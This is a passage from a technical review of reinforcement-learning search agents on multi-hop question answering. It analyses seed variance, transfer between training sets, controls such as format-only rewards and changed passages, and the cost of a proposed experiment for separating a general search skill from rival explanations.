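The full runs of Jayadas and colleagues differ in length as well as seed, and a longer run has more time to learn and more checkpoints to choose from. Comparing the full runs therefore mixes the effects of seed and length. For F1 alone, the standard deviation between runs is 0.019 up to step 180 and 0.031 over the full runs. Treating 0.031 as seed variation would raise the estimated number of seeds needed to detect a two-point difference from 15 to 38.

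Stopping every run at step 180 is fairer, but the choice of step still matters. With seed 44, the exact-match policy improved from 0.249 to 0.318 between steps 180 and 310, while the policy trained with F1 and the floor barely changed and ended up behind. Over the full runs, exact match came last with two of the three seeds. If the reward made no difference, exact match would come last at least that often with probability 7/27, or 0.26. A reward that gives credit only for perfect answers may take longer to work. The experiment supports the claim that exact match is worse for this model in the first 180 steps, but not that it remains worse with more training.

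### Which gains are large enough?

ReSearch doesn't repeat any training run with a new seed, but it trains four different models and tests each on four benchmarks. All 16 scores are higher than the best baseline's. The smallest gain is 3.0 points, for the 32-billion-parameter base model on HotpotQA. That is about two standard errors if HotpotQA scores vary between seeds as much as they did for SD-Search. The next smallest gain is 4.9 points, and most are above 10. Chance is a very poor explanation for these gains, or for those of Jayadas and colleagues over their untrained model.

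Rankings of trained policies are much less certain. Ma and colleagues tested 11 variants of SD-Search, each with one component changed, and every variant scored lower on average than the original. They report multiple seeds only for the three main methods. If each variant is a single run, its score has to be about 1.7 points below SD-Search's five-seed average for the difference to be distinguishable from chance, and only four of the 11 meet that threshold. Because all 11 scored lower, the results suggest that the design is good overall, but the evidence for most of the individual components is weak.

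Search-R1's instruction-tuned policies beat rejection sampling by about four points on the five unseen benchmarks, with one run of each method. If runs vary as little as those of SD-Search, the lead is about 3.5 standard errors. If they vary as much as those of the 0.8-billion-parameter model, it is 1.5. Even with that much variation, four runs of each method would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about four points.

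## Would another training set, corpus or kind of question give the same transfer?

Training on MuSiQue with more seeds would show how reliably that dataset produces a policy that transfers, but not whether another dataset would do the same. Yet the usual conclusion, that training on one multi-hop dataset teaches a general skill, is about multi-hop datasets in general.

### Why more seeds can't replace another training set

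Suppose that a policy's average gain on unseen benchmarks is

gain = μ + D + S,

where μ is the average gain over all the training sets that researchers might have used, D is how far the gain from this particular training set lies above or below μ, and S is the effect of the seed. With d training sets and m seeds for each, and leaving aside the choice of test questions, the estimate of μ has a standard error of

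√(σ_D²/d + σ_S²/(dm)).

If transfer has a standard deviation of 5 points between training sets and 2 points between seeds, one training set with three seeds gives a standard error of 5.1 points. Using 100 seeds only reduces it to 5.0, while using three training sets with one seed each reduces it to 3.1.

The 5 points are invented, and a study with a single training set can't provide a real estimate, because D is the same in all its scores. Jayadas and colleagues have only one value of D, although they have 63 scores from nine runs on seven benchmarks.

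Testing a policy on more benchmarks also doesn't show whether another training set would give the same transfer. *GRASP* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on HotpotQA and tested it on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. All three scores measure the same trained policy, so if HotpotQA happens to teach unusually useful habits, all three will be high.

There is some reason to think that D can be large. Song and colleagues trained the same model separately on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the two policies' scores on Bamboogle differed by 17.6 points, or 22 questions. That is far more than the spread between seeds that Ma and colleagues found on the same benchmark, though Song and colleagues trained only once on each set.

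### What happens when researchers swap the training set?

*When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports one of the more encouraging results from changing the training set. A retrieval policy trained on HotpotQA scored 68.9 F1 on MuSiQue, compared with 71.2 for one trained on MuSiQue itself.

The transfer is less complete than these scores make it look, because training changes only a small part of the system. The model that does the reasoning, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, stays frozen. A small separate network decides after each reasoning step whether to search, and another produces the query. REINFORCE trains the two together, with a reward equal to the answer's F1 minus a penalty for searches and delay. The same frozen model already scores 65.4 with IRCoT, which needs no training. Training on MuSiQue added 5.8 points over IRCoT and training on HotpotQA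 added 3.5, so about 60% of the gain carried over. The policy also differs in kind from ReSearch's, because ReSearch trains the language model that reasons and answers.

*From Roots to Rewards* (2025) tests policies that steer a tree-shaped reasoning process on datasets they were not trained on. On HotpotQA, a policy trained on MuSiQue scored 63.0%, almost the same as the 63.4% after training on 2WikiMultiHopQA, although the two policies used different settings. Both fell about seven points short of the 70.4% that the paper gives for training on HotpotQA itself. The paper takes a different comparison as a sign that the training set matters: policies trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA scored 63.4% on HotpotQA but 36.6% on MuSiQue. That gap is between two test sets, and MuSiQue is harder for nearly every system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the training set.

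The effect of a training set can also depend on the algorithm. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, adding HotpotQA to Natural Questions produced a gain of 2.8 points with the paper's own method for stabilising training and 0.9 points with ordinary GRPO.

### Generated questions instead of MuSiQue

In *SAGE*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner swap of training data, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate the questions. The model starts from a random Wikipedia document and writes a question that should need a given number of searches, from three to seven. A second agent tries to answer it. If the agent fails or needs too few searches, the first model is given both search records and rewrites the question.

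They trained Qwen2.5 models separately on 20,000 of these questions and on MuSiQue's 20,000, using the same algorithm and the same reward from a language-model judge. They also tested released Search-R1 policies trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The table gives judged accuracy in per cent. FRAMES is a set of human-written multi-hop questions.

| Size and training set | Generated questions | MuSiQue | FRAMES |
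|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Natural Questions and HotpotQA | 15.9 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| 3B, MuSiQue | 22.4 | 19.4 | 21.5 |
| 3B, generated questions | 28.5 | 19.9 | 23.8 |
| 7B, Natural Questions and HotpotQA | 29.1 | 18.9 | 26.2 |
| 7B, MuSiQue | 29.6 | 21.6 | 25.0 |
| 7B, generated questions | 38.1 | 22.3 | 32.3 |

At both model sizes, the policy trained on generated questions did as well on MuSiQue as the policy trained on MuSiQue. This is good evidence that the gains on MuSiQue don't depend on training on MuSiQue's style of question. The Search-R1 rows are harder to interpret, because those policies were trained with an exact-match reward and the smaller one started from a base model instead of an instruction-tuned one.

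On FRAMES, the larger policy trained on generated questions scored 7.3 points higher than the one trained on MuSiQue, a difference of about two standard errors with 300 test questions. The generated questions call for a wider range of reasoning. In a sample of 100 solutions to each kind of question, 35% of the solutions to generated questions involved a calculation, compared with 5% for MuSiQue.

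Xu, Han and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on four versions of the generated set, which differ in how many times the question writer received feedback.

| Rounds of feedback | Generated questions | MuSiQue | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 | 18.7 | 29.0 |
| 1 | 33.6 | 19.5 | 29.3 |
| 2 | 38.1 | 22.3 | 32.3 |
| 3 | 34.1 | 20.9 | 28.1 |

The main comparison uses the version of the training set with two rounds, which did best on all three tests. With the other three versions, the lead over the MuSiQue-trained policy on FRAMES shrinks to 3 to 4 points, and all three score below that policy on MuSiQue. Two rounds may be best, or that run may have been lucky. Either way, the policies trained on these four sets differ by about four points on each test, even though the sets came from the same generator and the same copy of Wikipedia.

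More questions from the same datasets don't seem to improve transfer. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 9,000, 15,000 or 45,000 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, with fewer passes through the larger sets to keep the total amount of training the same. With the Search-R1 method, exact match on PopQA, which none of the policies trained on, fell from 43.8% with the smallest set to 40.5% with the largest. With GiGPO, it fell from 44.7% to 43.7%. The main benefit of the largest set was more stable training.

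### Longer chains

MuSiQue's questions have at most four hops and HotpotQA's have two. In *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built two harder test sets, HotpotQA-Long and 2Wiki-Long, with chains of three to five hops. They tested the released 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 policy and a small retriever of their own, which adds each passage it finds to its next query and writes no text. They trained the retriever on 1,800 MuSiQue questions with annotated passages, without reinforcement learning.

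A chain counts as complete if all its passages are among the first ten retrieved. The table also gives the average number of needed passages found, which is recall multiplied by the length of the chain.

| Test set and hops | Questions | Search-R1, complete | Search-R1, passages found | MuSiQue-trained retriever, complete | MuSiQue-trained retriever, passages found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA-Long, 3 | 100 | 49% | 2.3 | 57% | 2.3 |
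| HotpotQA-Long, 4 | 100 | 23% | 2.4 | 25% | 2.2 |
| HotpotQA-Long, 5 | 100 | 5% | 2.0 | 7% | 1.9 |
| 2Wiki-Long, 3 | 170 | 65% | 2.5 | 56% | 2.3 |
| 2Wiki-Long, 4 | 45 | 0% | 1.7 | 6% | 1.9 |
| 2Wiki-Long, 5 | 12 | 0% | 2.0 | 3% | 2.2 |

None of the nine systems tested on 2Wiki-Long completed more than one in ten of the four-hop or five-hop chains. But the groups are small, and a system that would complete 22% of five-hop chains on average would still fail all 12 about one time in twenty. HotpotQA-Long has 100 questions at each length, so it is better evidence that completion falls steeply as chains get longer.

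Search-R1 found about two of the needed passages whatever the length of the chain, probably because chains usually break at the second or third hop and the search then misses the later passages. The test's limits may also contribute. The policy could search only four times, with three passages per search, so a five-hop chain would need at least one search to find two of the needed passages. Only ten passages count, and the first three searches can fill nine of those places. These limits can't be the main explanation, though, because the small retriever took eight steps and didn't find more passages on average.

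These results show that Search-R1 is weak on long chains, but they don't show that its training failed to transfer to them. Qiu and colleagues don't test the model before reinforcement learning, when it might have done much worse. Part of HotpotQA-Long also comes from HotpotQA, which Search-R1 trained on, and Search-R1 was tested with a different retriever from the one it trained with.

Training on MuSiQue doesn't guarantee success on long chains either. Q-RAG, another retriever trained on MuSiQue but with reinforcement learning, completed 12% of the three-hop chains in HotpotQA-Long, compared with 57% for the retriever in the table. The two use different underlying models, so the training method may not explain the difference.

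*SAGE* also reports accuracy by the number of searches a question was meant to need. The 7-billion-parameter policy trained on MuSiQue answered 48.3% of the generated questions meant to need three searches and 21.2% of those meant to need seven. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 80.0% to 37.3% on the same questions. The policy's accuracy was therefore 60% of Gemini's at three searches and 57% at seven, although it was only 43% at four and five. Much of the fall with length seems to come from the questions being harder for any model. Gemini also generated the questions, which may inflate its scores.

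### Does a larger search budget help?

A policy that has learned to search until it has enough evidence might benefit from being allowed to search more. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B policies with limits of 4 to 32 search turns and tested each policy under every limit. They report that raising the limit at test time above the training limit never added more than 0.3 points to average EM. Their detailed results show a slightly larger but still tiny gain of 0.5 points for the Search-R1 policy trained with a limit of 8.

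That policy normally makes about four searches per question, so it didn't use the extra budget. The test questions rarely need many searches, so the experiment doesn't show what the policy would do with a question that needs ten.

The Search-R1 policy trained and tested with a limit of 32 scored 43.3%, compared with 49.5% for the one trained and tested with a limit of 4. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower score to unstable training over long rollouts.

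### Leaving Wikipedia

All the training sets discussed so far rely on Wikipedia. *AgentTune* (2026) trains a policy with GRPO on CUAD, a collection of commercial contracts, and EM on new CUAD questions rose from 60% to 69%. The paper then tests the policy, without further training, on merger agreements (MAUD), privacy policies (PrivacyQA) and non-disclosure agreements (ContractNLI). The policy found the right document for 83% of PrivacyQA queries before training and 98% after. On MAUD it had little room to improve, rising from 98% to 100%. It made fewer searches on all three collections after training.

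This suggests that transfer from one training set isn't limited to Wikipedia. But all four collections contain only legal documents, and finding the right document is much simpler than following a chain of facts through several.

Moving to the open web changes the search engine as well as the documents. Xu, Han and colleagues tested their Wikipedia-trained policies with Google Search on GAIA, a set of varied assistant tasks, and on BrowseComp, whose questions ask for facts that are very hard to find. At 7 billion parameters, the policy trained on MuSiQue scored 15.6% on GAIA and 2.1% on BrowseComp, and the one trained on generated questions scored 24.0% and 2.6%. Its lead on the 103 GAIA questions is only about 1.5 standard errors, and its lead on BrowseComp is about one question in 200. Xu, Han and colleagues describe these results as effective transfer to a new search tool. The policies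 do still work with Google Search, but without scores for the untrained models we can't tell whether training on Wikipedia helped.

*WebSeer* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does include an untrained model. Its policy was trained with supervised learning and then reinforcement learning, using questions from several datasets and searches restricted to Wikipedia. The table gives judged accuracy in per cent for 14-billion-parameter models. FanOutQA questions require facts from many documents, while SimpleQA questions each require a single, often obscure fact.

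| System | Search tool | FanOutQA | FRAMES | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5 | Web search | 45.5 | 52.7 | 85.7 |
| WebSeer | Web search | 55.4 | 56.1 | 90.0 |
| Search-R1 | Local Wikipedia | 12.6 | 29.5 | 36.4 |

Search-R1 could search only a local copy of Wikipedia, while the other two systems could search the web. This difference could partly explain Search-R1's low scores, which He and colleagues take as a sign that reinforcement learning alone generalises poorly. The fairer comparison is between the first two rows, where training added 10 points on FanOutQA, 3 on FRAMES and 4 on SimpleQA. The FRAMES gain is about one standard error.

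The search tool alone makes a large difference. Elsewhere in the paper, the untrained model scores 65.4% on SimpleQA, apparently with local retrieval, so web search added about 20 points. The 65.4% is still 29 points above Search-R1's score. On HotpotQA, with local retrieval, Search-R1 beat the untrained model by 69.8% to 62.9%. If both systems had the same tools and documents, training on Natural Questions and HotpotQA improved performance on one kind of question and made it much worse on another. A difference in prompts or in how much of each page the model could read might also explain the SimpleQA gap.

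### Is the policy failing, or the model or the retriever?

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes it easier to separate these causes, because every system searches the same 100,195 documents. The collection covers 830 BrowseComp questions, which need about six documents each. With BM25, a retriever that matches keywords, a 32-billion-parameter Search-R1 policy answered 3.9% of the questions correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 55.9%.

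The retriever can't explain the gap between these two systems, but it may partly explain Search-R1's low score. When Chen, Ma and colleagues replaced BM25 with a stronger retriever based on embeddings, GPT-5's score rose to 70.1% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 14.3% to 36.8%. BM25's settings also matter. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) reports that switching to settings suited to long documents, while keeping the same collection and the same agent built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, raised recall by 77% and accuracy by 71% in relative terms.

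The documents are also much longer than those in Search-R1's training. They average more than 5,000 words, of which the policy sees only the beginning, while Wiki-18's passages are about 100 words long.

GPT-5 is a far more capable model than the one behind Search-R1, so the gap between their scores is weak evidence about the effect of search training. The same 32-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, with the same retriever, would be a much better comparison. If it scored 1%, Search-R1's 3.9% would be evidence of transfer, and if it scored 8%, training would have lowered the score. Small models may score too low for even this comparison to work. In the *SAGE* experiments, all three 3-billion-parameter policies scored 1.0% on BrowseComp, whatever they had trained on, so those scores can't show which training set transfers best.

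## What experiment would separate a general search skill from its rivals?

Most studies so far test only one or two of the rival explanations, and their results are hard to combine because they use different models, prompts and retrievers. One experiment could test nearly all the explanations on the same policies. Researchers would train one model separately on each of four datasets, with several seeds, and test every policy on all four.

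### The training runs

The training sets could be MuSiQue, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Natural Questions. Natural Questions is useful because most of its questions need only one search. If policies trained on it do as well on multi-hop questions as policies trained on the other three, the gains don't come from multi-hop training.

Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model Jayadas and colleagues used, is small enough to train many times. Every policy would get 19,000 questions and the same prompt, retriever and number of steps, with five seeds for each dataset. The reward would be F1 without the floor, because the floor rewards correct format, which the experiment needs to test separately.

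The policies should search the corpus that Zhao and colleagues repaired, since missing evidence could handicap some training sets more than others. All tests should also run on the same machines and software. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, one model's score on a 30-question mathematics test varied by up to 8%.

A fifth test set would use invented facts, such as the SynthWorlds questions with invented names. No policy would train on it.

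### The transfer ratio

The results form a matrix with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. The EM scores below are invented, and each stands for an average over five seeds.

| Training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Natural Questions | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, best prompt | 4 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 6 |
| Reward for format alone | 7 | 26 | 22 | 30 | 9 |
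| MuSiQue | 16 | 32 | 30 | 32 | 20 |
| HotpotQA | 12 | 36 | 28 | 34 | 17 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 9 | 28 | 38 | 31 | 15 |
| Natural Questions | 8 | 28 | 23 | 38 | 11 |

The transfer ratio measures how much of the gain from training on a dataset a policy can get by training on a different one:

transfer ratio = (out-of-domain score − untrained score) / (in-domain score − untrained score).

On HotpotQA, the policies trained on MuSiQue gain 32 − 12 = 20 points and those trained on HotpotQA gain 36 − 12 = 24, so the ratio is 20/24 = 0.83. From HotpotQA to MuSiQue, the ratio is (12 − 4)/(16 − 4) = 0.67. All three scores in each ratio come from the same test set, which avoids the problem that MuSiQue is harder than the other benchmarks. The invented facts have no in-domain policy, so that column can only show gains in points.

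### When does the ratio mislead?

A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a search skill transferred. In the invented matrix, rewarding format alone raises the HotpotQA score by 14 points. Suppose every policy gets this gain c, and then gains a further g points if it trained on another dataset or G points if it trained on HotpotQA. The ratio is

(c + g) / (c + G).

With c = 14 and G = 10, the ratio is 0.58 even if g is zero, so researchers should also calculate it with the format-only score in place of the untrained one. The ratio from MuSiQue to HotpotQA then falls from 0.83 to (32 − 26)/(36 − 26) = 0.60, and the ratio from Natural Questions to HotpotQA falls from 0.67 to 0.20.

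The ratio also becomes unstable when the in-domain gain is small. In *From Roots to Rewards*, a controller that chose its reasoning steps at random scored 62.4% on HotpotQA. With the same design and reward settings, a trained controller scored 61.0% after training on HotpotQA and 63.0% after training on MuSiQue. The ratio is (63.0 − 62.4)/(61.0 − 62.4) = −0.43, even though the controller trained on MuSiQue scored highest of the three.

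Even when gains are sizeable, the ratio between them is uncertain. If runs vary by 1.9 points, as they did for Jayadas and colleagues with the F1 reward, the ratio of 0.67 from HotpotQA to MuSiQue has a 95% interval of about ±0.17 with five seeds. If both gains were a quarter as large, the interval would be ±0.67.

A ratio above 1 may mean only that the in-domain training set is a poor one. Song and colleagues' policy trained on HotpotQA scored higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA than their policy trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA itself, so the ratio would be above 1 for any untrained score below both. The raw scores should therefore always appear beside the ratios.

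### Four controls

Researchers should give the untrained model the best prompt they can find for it, chosen on questions outside the test sets. Every trained policy would then start from that prompt.

The format-only policies would receive a reward of 1 if they finished within the budget, made at least one valid search and gave a readable answer, whether or not it was correct. Without the search requirement, they would probably learn to answer immediately, and the control would not teach them to use the search tool.

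In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave models the evidence instead of having them search for it, and rewarded them only for putting an answer between the right markers. The effect depended heavily on the model. F1 on HotpotQA rose from 0.02 to 0.43 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct but only from 0.36 to 0.38 for Qwen3-0.6B. Jayadas and colleagues' model rarely gave a valid answer at first, so it might gain a lot from such a reward.

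The format-only runs should be as long as the others. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), which trained models on mathematics, a format-only reward matched a correctness reward for about 15 steps and accounted for roughly 85% of the early improvement, but then produced almost no further gain, even after 100 steps. For search policies, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) found that training converged faster when a format reward was added to the answer reward, but that doesn't show what a format reward would achieve alone.

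Rejection sampling would use the same questions and number of rollouts as reinforcement learning, and collect new rollouts from the improved model several times during training.

The last control gives each policy the correct evidence and removes its search tool. If training raises scores here as much as it does with search, the policy has improved at reading or answering, not searching. This is plausible because when Kabra, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic problems, its F1 on HotpotQA with the evidence supplied rose from 0.36 to 0.48.

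Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) show in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* why the experiment must remove the search tool. They gave two agents a decisive passage at the start and let them keep searching. Compared with a neutral passage, it raised accuracy by 51.0 points for a Qwen3.5 model and 22.4 points for Nemotron, an Nvidia model. But in 19 of 51 episodes, Nemotron searched until its budget ran out and never answered. If the tool is available, a low score could mean that the agent can't use the evidence or that it can't stop searching.

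### What does each explanation predict?

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping datasets | Gains mainly on questions that an overlap audit flags | Similar gains on the other questions |
| Parametric memory | Little gain on invented facts; the same answers when passages change | Large gains on invented facts; answers that follow changed passages |
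| Shortcuts | Better answers without better evidence coverage | Better coverage, and later queries that depend on earlier passages |
| Format and finishing | Format-only policies score nearly as well as the others | A clear lead over them in both coverage and answers |
| Ability the model already had | The best prompt or rejection sampling does as well on unseen datasets | A clear lead for reinforcement learning over both |
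| A lucky seed or checkpoint | Gains that vary widely between seeds, or shrink when separate questions decide the checkpoint | Similar gains with all five seeds under that rule |
| Small test sets | Gains that disappear with more questions | Gains several times the standard error on 2,000 questions |
| A narrow skill | Transfer only between similar datasets | Similar transfer between all pairs, and gains on invented facts |

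If the policy has learned a general search skill, most of the outcomes in the right-hand column should occur together. The exception is the lead over prompting and rejection sampling, because methods other than reinforcement learning could also produce a general skill.

Several explanations could each be partly true. If half of the gain comes from format and half from better searching, the format-only policies will show about half of the gain, so the size of each difference matters more than a verdict on each row.

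### Checkpoints and a fixed analysis

For each policy, the experimenters should hold out 500 questions from its training dataset and use them to choose the checkpoint. For MuSiQue, the held-out questions must not share any hops with the remaining training questions, or the choice will favour checkpoints that have memorised hops.

Qiu and colleagues choose checkpoints using 200 MuSiQue questions that they keep out of training. Huang and colleagues always report the final checkpoint, which is simpler. But when Zhao and colleagues chose checkpoints on validation questions, most runs had peaked in the first half of training, so the final checkpoint can understate a method's performance.

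Before looking at any test score, the researchers should also publish their main comparison, their rule for failed runs and the smallest difference they would consider important. A sensible main comparison would set the evidence coverage of the format-only policies on the three multi-hop datasets against that of policies trained on a different dataset from the one being tested. The researchers would resample both seeds and questions to calculate the confidence interval.

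Researchers can still change a published plan if they disclose the changes. Pagadala and colleagues fixed their main quantities before collecting the full set of responses. They could not fit the statistical model they had planned, so they reported which one they used instead, and they labelled their later analyses as exploratory.

For every cell of the matrix, the experiment should report right and wrong answers separately by coverage, meaning whether the policy retrieved all the evidence. If training mainly increases right answers given without all the evidence, memory or shortcuts become a more likely explanation. A policy that searches more also collects more passages, so its coverage should be compared with that of a single search that returns the same number of passages.

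But annotated evidence can miss useful documents. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removed one document at a time from an agent's rollouts and replayed the rest. About a third of the documents the agent read affected the outcome but looked worthless to a model that read them in isolation. Some of these may have helped by supplying a name for the next query.

### Does the policy follow a changed passage?

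Coverage shows that the policy found a passage, but not that the policy used it. To test this, researchers can change the passage during a rollout. Take the question about where the singer behind the fragrance Curious was born:

1. Run the policy until its first search returns the passage that names Britney Spears.
2. Replace her name with Dolly Parton's in that passage, and in any later passage about the fragrance.
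3. Let the policy continue, and record its next query and its answer.
4. Replay the same rollout from the same point without the change.

A policy that uses the passage should next search for Parton's birthplace. If it searches for Spears's, it is probably relying on memory. Researchers could instead leave the first passage alone and change Spears's birthplace in the second, which would test whether the answer follows the text. A model that reads well but searches badly could pass that test, so changing the bridge entity is the better test of searching in steps.

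Hiding a passage is a weaker test. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for the causes of data faults, hid key evidence at the moment an agent uncovered it. The agents changed their diagnoses only moderately often. When they didn't, they might not have needed the evidence or might have found the same information elsewhere. Without repeated runs in which nothing was hidden, it's also unclear how often the diagnoses would have changed anyway. *DataTrace* suggests a decoy as a stronger test, because a policy that gives the decoy's answer must have got it from the passage.

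A policy that ignores a changed passage may still have read it. When Pagadala and colleagues added a confident statement of a model's own earlier wrong answer to the conversation, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points, even though the supplied passages contained the right answer. Following every change isn't ideal either, since a careful assistant might reasonably doubt that Parton launched Curious. *DeepStress* (2026) tests whether agents notice when retrieved documents are made less trustworthy, relevant or factual.

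The invented facts avoid this conflict because the model has no memory of them that could contradict the changed passage. The experiment should also run the same test on the untrained model. If that model already follows changed passages as often as the trained policies do, the behaviour didn't come from training.

### What would it cost?

Jayadas and colleagues report $120–140 of rented computing for each full pass through MuSiQue. If the other datasets and rejection sampling cost about the same per run, the full experiment would cost:

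| Part | Runs | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four training sets, five seeds each | 20 | $2,400–2,800 |
| Format-only reward, five seeds | 5 | $600–700 |
| Rejection sampling, five seeds | 5 | $600–700 |
| Total | 30 | $3,600–4,200 |

Testing could easily cost more than training. A full training run by Jayadas and colleagues generates 312 × 64 × 5, or about 100,000, rollouts, while testing its 31 checkpoints on all 51,713 questions takes 1.6 million. Testing each checkpoint on 500 validation questions, and only the chosen one on 2,000 test questions from each of the five sets, would take just 25,500 rollouts per policy. The tests with changed passages and supplied evidence would add another 5,000. Even if these rollouts cost as much as training ones, they would add only about 30% to the cost of training, for a total of roughly $4,700–5,500, excluding failed runs and salaries.

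A larger model might not cost much more. Huang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 14,000 questions in 28–31 hours on two A100 processors. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, each run would cost $112–124, though they limited rollouts to only four turns.

A small laboratory could drop rejection sampling and use two seeds instead of five. Four training sets and the format-only control would then take ten runs, costing $1,200–1,400 before testing. The laboratory should keep all four training sets, because more seeds can't show how much the choice of dataset matters. The best prompt, the supplied evidence, the invented facts and the changed passages need no extra training, so there is little reason to drop them.

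### Which parts already exist?

| Study | What it already does | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| *From Roots to Rewards* | Trains on each of three datasets and tests on the others | Trains only a small controller, not the language model |
| Guo and colleagues | Compare HotpotQA and MuSiQue training on MuSiQue | The reverse direction; training of the reasoning model |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Train on HotpotQA and test on three datasets, with 500 questions each | Other training sets |
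| Goel and colleagues | Train on MuSiQue and report coverage beside answers on four datasets | Other training sets; a format-only control |
| Zhao and colleagues | Repair the corpus and choose checkpoints on validation questions | Separate training on each dataset |
| Kabra, Yin and colleagues | Train on invented facts with two seeds; test a format-only reward | A search tool |
| Pagadala and colleagues | Supply evidence under a fixed analysis plan | A comparison before and after training |

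The quickest start would be to take policies that researchers have already released and run the tests that need no training. For example, Zhao and colleagues have published all their trained models, and ReSearch's are also available.

### What would a clean result leave unproved?

Even if every policy transferred well, beat the format-only control, found more evidence and followed changed passages, four training sets would be a small sample. If half of all such datasets failed to teach a transferable skill, four chosen at random would still all succeed one time in 16. These four also aren't a random sample, since they all rely on Wikipedia and have short answers.

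The result would also apply to one small model and one retriever, and it would leave conflicting sources and unanswerable questions untested.

This result also wouldn't show that reinforcement learning had created the skill. Qwen3.5-0.8B already had some training in using tools, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce searches that the policy sometimes makes. Even a clear lead over the best prompt and rejection sampling could mean that reinforcement learning made an existing skill much more reliable.
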